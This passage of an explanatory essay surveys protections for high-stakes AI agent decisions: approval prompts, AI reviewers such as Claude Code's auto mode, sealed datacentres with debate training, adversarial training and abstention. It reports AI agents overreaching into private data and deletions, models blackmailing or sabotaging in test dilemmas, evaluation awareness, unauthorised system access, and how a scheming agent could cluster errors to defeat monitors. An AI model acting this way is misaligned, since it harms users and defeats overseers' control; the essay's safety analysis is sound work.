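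Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so they could drive "more decisively". This may be the right fix, since information about an outage reduces a car's uncertainty. But it also means the fleet will send fewer questions in an emergency.

Coding agents can usually wait without hurting anyone, but waiting wastes time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that frequent prompts prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. An agent that asks a question ten minutes into an overnight task may do nothing until morning. It can save some of this time by holding the risky action for review and continuing with any work that doesn't depend on it.

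This gives developers a commercial reason to ask users less often. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, in which an AI model reviews actions in place of the user, submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though the keenest users may be the quickest to adopt it. Developers also have a safety reason. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frustrated users switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

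### Fewer and better-chosen questions

If an agent asked only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8 per cent of the total, the reviewer with 1,000 requests a day would get eight. If the harmful request was among them, the reviewer would have to find it among eight requests instead of 1,000. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly proposes stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

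*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, in which a person approves a whole plan once instead of approving every step. People do seem to read plans. But the PocketOS agent came up with its deletion partway through a task, so a plan approved beforehand would not have included it.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough by itself to get people to stop bad actions. In one of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven cases of overreach. People approved 46 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from fewer prompts for people who face hundreds.

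### AI reviewers for routine requests

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, and sends riskier actions to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot get an action approved by arguing for it. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

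OpenAI's Auto-review works similarly. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found another way to proceed, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

| Reviewer | Source | Harmful requests stopped | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an ordinary prompt | Hossain and colleagues | 45% | 8% |
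| Person ruling on every action | Yan | 60% | 6% |
| Paid tester, one planted command | Anthropic | 14% | – |
| Auto mode, same planted commands | Anthropic | 89% | – |
| Auto mode, real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto-review, synthetic cases of overreach | Trębacz and colleagues | 90% | 0.9% |

The figures for AI reviewers come from the companies that sell them, and the 83 per cent figure is based on only 52 cases. Even so, the gap is wide enough to strongly support using AI reviewers for routine requests. Data from live use also support this. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the kind of work they were doing may explain part of the difference.

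AI reviewers also miss dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Auto mode also let through the database update that would have deleted three tables, because the user had requested exactly that command. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

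Both companies limit their claims, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given how its testers performed, that advice makes sense only if the person gets few such requests and has time to study each one.

### A second reviewer

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues for combining people and AI because they make different mistakes. AI models, unlike people, don't get tired.

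Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of that assumption. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of these if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, but they caught six. Adding the testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. More attentive people might add much more, but reviewers may also pay less attention to a request if they know an AI model has already checked it.

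### Refusal as the default

A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. Each of the 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreach, more than either of the other groups. The comparison is imperfect, because only people who had chosen "ask" saw these questions and Yan recruited some of the group separately. Still, they felt about as much in control as the other groups did. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes perceived oversight, which is how well people think they checked an agent's work, from effective oversight, which is whether they found and fixed the problem.

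Automatic refusal would have worked well for private data. The assistant tried to read bank transactions and private messages, which it did not need for its tasks. It made 70 attempts across the 35 participants, and 36 succeeded. Automatic refusal would have stopped all 36 without delaying any of the day's work. For spending, however, it would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. Automatic refusal is therefore most useful for narrow kinds of action that the agent's job does not require.

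Auto mode has a few such rules. Its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This makes approving harder than refusing, when it is usually easier. A refusal also has to cover the outcome, not just one command. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent carry on in another way, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

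## What else could protect high-stakes decisions?

Asking a human before acting does not protect people if the agent fails to ask or the human fails to stop a harmful proposal, and either can happen. Developers have other options that do not need a person to answer just before the agent acts. They can set up the deployment so that no single mistake is catastrophic, train the agent to behave well even on rare inputs, or have it do nothing in unfamiliar cases.

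### A sealed datacentre

Christiano treated low stakes as an assumption about the world, but a developer can sometimes make that assumption true. Buhl and colleagues sketch how this might work for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in which it might do what would take a human one or two weeks. It can use the computers in any way during this period. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. Another copy of the model advises developers but cannot run code.

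If the agent deletes every file in the datacentre, the reset repairs the damage. The agent can do lasting harm only by sending out false research, hiding malicious code in its output, or escaping. The sketch works through only the first of these threats.

The developers train the agent through debates between two copies of the model. One copy breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. Training continues during deployment, with a debate about every action the agent takes. Before anyone uses the finished paper, a checking version of the model debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time.

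The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues.
4. With so few errors, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the model holds back good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping one debater fixed while training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence it was not holding back.

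The second claim fails if a false answer can win. A debater might build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in any practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues chose a form of debate in which this strategy should lose, but it works only on questions where small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the answer.

The third claim is the low-stakes argument for continued training, and the fourth depends on how many mistakes a disaster requires.

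### How many bad actions does sabotage take?

Buhl and colleagues again treat every error as the worst possible. They ask how many separate bad actions the agent would need to take to sabotage the research, and call this number Z. For example, the agent might have to fake some data, run a misleading experiment and write a false conclusion that passes the final check.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, for an average of one bad action per run. If sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run and errors are independent, sabotage succeeds about once in nine million runs. At two runs a day, that is once in more than 12,000 years. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

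| Error rate | Bad actions needed (Z) | How errors occur | Share of runs with successful sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | Independently | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.1% | 5 | Independently | 1 in 275 |
| 0.5% | 10 | Independently | 1 in 32 |
| 0.1% | 10 | Ten in every tenth run, none in the others | 1 in 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | Independently | 63 in 100 |

Coordination weakens the argument most. An agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the next still has an average error rate of 0.1 per cent, but it succeeds every five days. The average rate guarantees only that at most one run in ten contains ten or more bad actions. Any stronger guarantee depends on assuming that bad actions are independent.

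A scheming agent has a reason to group its errors, but errors can also cluster without any plan. An agent that misunderstands one statistical method may misuse it in every experiment of a run. Resetting the datacentre stops an agent from leaving notes for the next run, though copies with the same weights might make matching choices without communicating. Z can also fall during deployment, because continued training may make the agent more capable, so it can do more with each action.

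The datacentre also has to stay sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were connected to the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and the environment was not the one Buhl and colleagues propose. But the incidents show that developers have to check that the datacentre is sealed, as well as design it to be.

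Even a perfect seal does not contain the consequences of the research. For example, people could release a misaligned model because they relied on a mistaken paper.

### Checking several actions before taking one

Buhl and colleagues say their argument does not cover high-stakes deployments. The fourth claim fails by definition when one bad action is enough to cause serious harm. The third also fails, because retraining would come too late. Developers would need some other assurance that a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use.

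One proposal is to oversee actions before the agent takes them. The agent would generate several candidate actions, and the methods that train it on finished actions would be applied to these candidates first. The error rate among candidates might then stay low even on new kinds of input, and choosing among many candidates could reduce errors further.

Buhl and colleagues expect this to help the third claim more than the fourth. Suppose choosing among candidates cuts the error rate a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent. If one bad action is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster in a run of 1,000 actions falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. At two runs a day, the chance of at least one disaster still reaches 50 per cent in five weeks. The hundredfold reduction is optimistic if the judge has a blind spot, because it affects the judge's assessment of every candidate.

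They also hope that judges will make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about minor ones, so that the errors that get through do little harm. But in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A judge who has heard two debaters' arguments may do better than a tired programmer answering an approval prompt.

Checking candidate actions resembles asking a human, except that a debate replaces the human. Its advantage is that it covers every action, whether or not the agent thinks it needs help. But each check takes computing time, so an agent that must act within a second may be able to consider few candidates or none.

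### Three ways to train for the worst case

When developers cannot lower the stakes, the model has to behave well on inputs nobody has tried. In 2018, Christiano discussed adversarial training, verification and transparency as approaches to this problem. He was mainly concerned about a system that stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. He thought eliminating every clumsy or erratic failure was neither necessary nor possible.

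Adversarial training relies on an opponent to search for failures, and that search has no natural end. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 20th then takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, but the 31st may occur outside the laboratory at any time. Letting the opponent change some of the model's internal calculations as well as its inputs can help, because it can then trigger a bad response without constructing the exact situation that would cause it.

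Verification replaces the search with a proof that no input makes the model break a given rule. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and nobody knows how to write "never do anything catastrophic" as a formal rule. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the human overseer as the rule. This overseer model could be slow because developers would not need it during deployment, but they would first have to justify trusting it.

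Transparency means looking inside a model to learn how it would act in other circumstances. Christiano gave the example of aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. From tests, the aliens might learn only that the humans always do the work, but by looking inside their heads, they could learn that the humans do it because they expect to die otherwise. He thought researchers had a good chance of finding hidden goals this way, because a model can only become skilled at something that is exercised during training. The machinery behind a competent betrayal should therefore be active during training, when researchers can look for it. But he warned against repeatedly training away whatever researchers find with transparency tools, because the remaining faults may be the ones the tools cannot detect.

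### Attacking a story generator

Ziegler and colleagues put adversarial training into practice in 2022. Their story generator took three sentences and generated a fourth, and a separate classifier rejected any sentence that seemed to describe a character being injured.

The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the results. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, and the language model GPT-3 then paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The attacks added about 19,000 training examples.

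Contractors then needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found also tended to be milder. In a small sample, the worst example that got past the original classifier referred to the loss of a hand, while the worst that got past the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But members of the research team could still get direct injuries past the classifier, using different tricks from the contractors'.

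Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The test set had 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both did well mainly because the researchers set a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This was a minor problem in this task because the generator could write another sentence. An agent that refused a quarter of legitimate database commands would be much less useful.

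The experiment therefore made deliberate attacks harder but did not eliminate failures. Anthropic has since built classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions. That is a large advance on 26 minutes, although the figures measure different things, since one injury was enough to defeat the story classifier but a universal jailbreak required more than one forbidden answer.

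### What a clean test proves

If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3, so after N tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

A test on 100,000 snippets with no failures would still be consistent with up to 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. To reach aviation's target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a developer would need three billion hours of testing without such an error. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, where N is the amount of testing. If the developer retrains the model to fix that failure, the earlier tests were of a different model, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

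Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared versions of their classifier. In 100,033 snippets of ordinary text, the best version missed two injuries and the worst missed three, a difference that could easily be chance. Targeted attacks find failures much faster than random tests, but they do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real users will produce the same inputs.

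The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour because the model recognised the tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers repaired the evaluation by suppressing this awareness inside the model, which then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 clean tests would have put the upper limit on that rate at 0.3 per cent.

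### How far does alignment training carry over?

Nobody can test every situation, so developers need good behaviour to carry over from training to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared ways to achieve this. They began with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes responded to fictional dilemmas by blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

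| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour helped only a little until the examples also included good reasons. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet the model trained on it behaved better when it faced dilemmas of its own. It also did better than the other versions on a broader audit of misbehaviour, with a small fraction of the data.

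Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Training on a test can therefore leave most of the problem in place while making the test less able to detect it.

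This matters more as fixes become easier to produce. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked by itself to look for training methods that would reduce ten types of failure, including privacy violations. It improved the benchmark results for all ten without making the models less capable. Such a system could repair known faults quickly, but a better benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations unlike the benchmark.

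Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the specification meant to govern their behaviour, before the usual alignment training on demonstrations. Two models with identical alignment training could then show different values in new situations, depending on which specification their documents had described. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means they cannot predict its behaviour from the demonstrations alone.

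In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over surprisingly far, but they do not claim to know when it will, and they say their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions.

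Transparency research has progressed, but in a more practical direction than Christiano hoped for. According to Nanda and colleagues and to Lindsey, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved from trying to explain whole networks to working on immediate safety problems. Anthropic already uses monitors based on a model's internal activity, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

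### Doing nothing when a case is unfamiliar

An agent can also limit harm by choosing not to act, without asking anyone. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has already learned a policy and must decide in each case whether to use it. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be.

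Suppose a delivery drone checks the wind before each flight. Flying is worthwhile in the usual wind, and staying on the ground is always safe. The drone measures how far the wind is from usual, and the value of a flight changes by at most L for each unit of that distance.

The drone first sets a trusted region around the usual conditions. The region's radius is ln T, the natural logarithm of the planned number of decisions, which is 13.8 units for a million flights. The drone never flies outside this region. It divides the inside into sections 0.01 units wide and learns about each one separately. It keeps flying in a section and recording the results until they show that flights there lose value on average, then stops flying there for good.

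With L = 1, a bad flight at the edge of the region has an expected loss of at most the value of about 14 perfect flights, which the drone can make up later. But a single flight in conditions a million units from normal might lose more than all the other flights could earn.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent needs this kind of caution. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always tries its policy on the first input can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution is sometimes not enough. If every input is T units from normal, one trial could lose about as much as T good decisions would gain, and an agent that never tries could miss all of those gains. No agent can do well in both cases, for the same reason that none can solve Heaven or Hell.

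When inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret tends to 0, measured against always making the better of the two choices. Leaving out constants, the total regret after T decisions is

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (chance that an input is outside the trusted region),

where n is again the number of measurements in each input. The first part is the loss from learning and the second is the value of safe opportunities that the agent gives up.

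This guarantee covers only the long run. An agent that never acts loses at most T. With one measurement per input, the learning part of the bound does not fall below T until about 24 million decisions. With ten measurements, that takes about 10^390 decisions. Abstention may work far better in practice than the bound suggests. A small piece of evidence for this is that the language-model agents became safer when their instructions let them quit.

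### What abstention assumes

Doing without a mentor requires stronger assumptions. The agent has to start with a policy that works in familiar cases and a fallback that is safe in every case. A drone has such a fallback only while it is on the ground. The agent also has to know how much noise there is in its results, roughly how many decisions it will make, and the value of L.

The abstaining agent must also see how well each action turned out, because it learns the value of a risky action only by taking it. The agent that Plaut and colleagues designed for avoiding catastrophe doesn't need this information, because it learns from what its mentor does. The trusted region keeps the harm from trying risky actions tolerable if harm grows gradually with distance. If a rotor breaks at a particular wind speed, the value of flying drops suddenly and the limit of 14 flights no longer holds.

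Irreparable harm also has a weaker meaning here. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any loss in their model can be offset if the deployment is long enough. The trusted region therefore grows with the number of planned decisions, from 13.8 units for a million flights to 20.7 for a billion, so a drone that will make more flights takes larger risks. An agent with a mentor instead becomes stricter about unfamiliar cases when it plans to run for longer. This is safer when the harm is a death, which no number of later deliveries can make up for. Liaw and Plaut suggest that later work could model such harm as a trap the agent cannot escape.

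### What each protection needs

| Protection | What the model has to do | What people have to do | What the environment has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before acting | Ask about harmful actions, unless a gate forces it to | Answer in time and stop harmful proposals | A safe wait for the answer |
| Sealing and resetting | Keep errors rare and uncoordinated, and stay inside | Judge debates well, maintain the seal and check what comes out | Work that can happen in isolation, where disaster takes many bad actions |
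| Training for the worst case | Carry good behaviour over to untested situations | Recognise catastrophic behaviour during training | Few dangerous situations that attackers and testers missed |
| Abstaining | Recognise unfamiliar cases and learn from results | Provide a sound starting policy and a safe fallback | A safe way to do nothing, and harm that grows gradually |

Sealing and asking work well together because the seal reduces the number of questions. A sealed agent that completes two runs a day takes 2,000 actions in that day. A person who approved each action would have about 14 seconds per action in an eight-hour day. A person who reviewed only the two finished papers would have four hours for each. The papers are harder to judge than most single commands, so the person may still need help from debate.

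An agent that asks for help can abstain when nobody answers. Asking also makes up for the main weakness of abstention, which is that an agent learns nothing about the actions it never takes. A drone that stays grounded in every strong wind will never find out which winds were safe to fly in, but an experienced pilot could show it which ones were.

Training for the worst case can help with all of these, since it leaves fewer harmful actions for them to stop. It may also encourage the model to ask a human before acting. Kutasov and colleagues generated their best examples of behaviour in dilemmas using instructions that included leaving final decisions to humans. But the failures that remain after training may be the ones a reviewer is least likely to catch.

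These combinations help most with work that people can isolate or postpone. They can do neither with an emergency operation by a surgical robot. A hospital could still test the robot on simulated patients, limit it to procedures it has practised and have a surgeon take over in unfamiliar cases. The surgeon would have to be ready before the operation starts, because there would be no time to send for one later.
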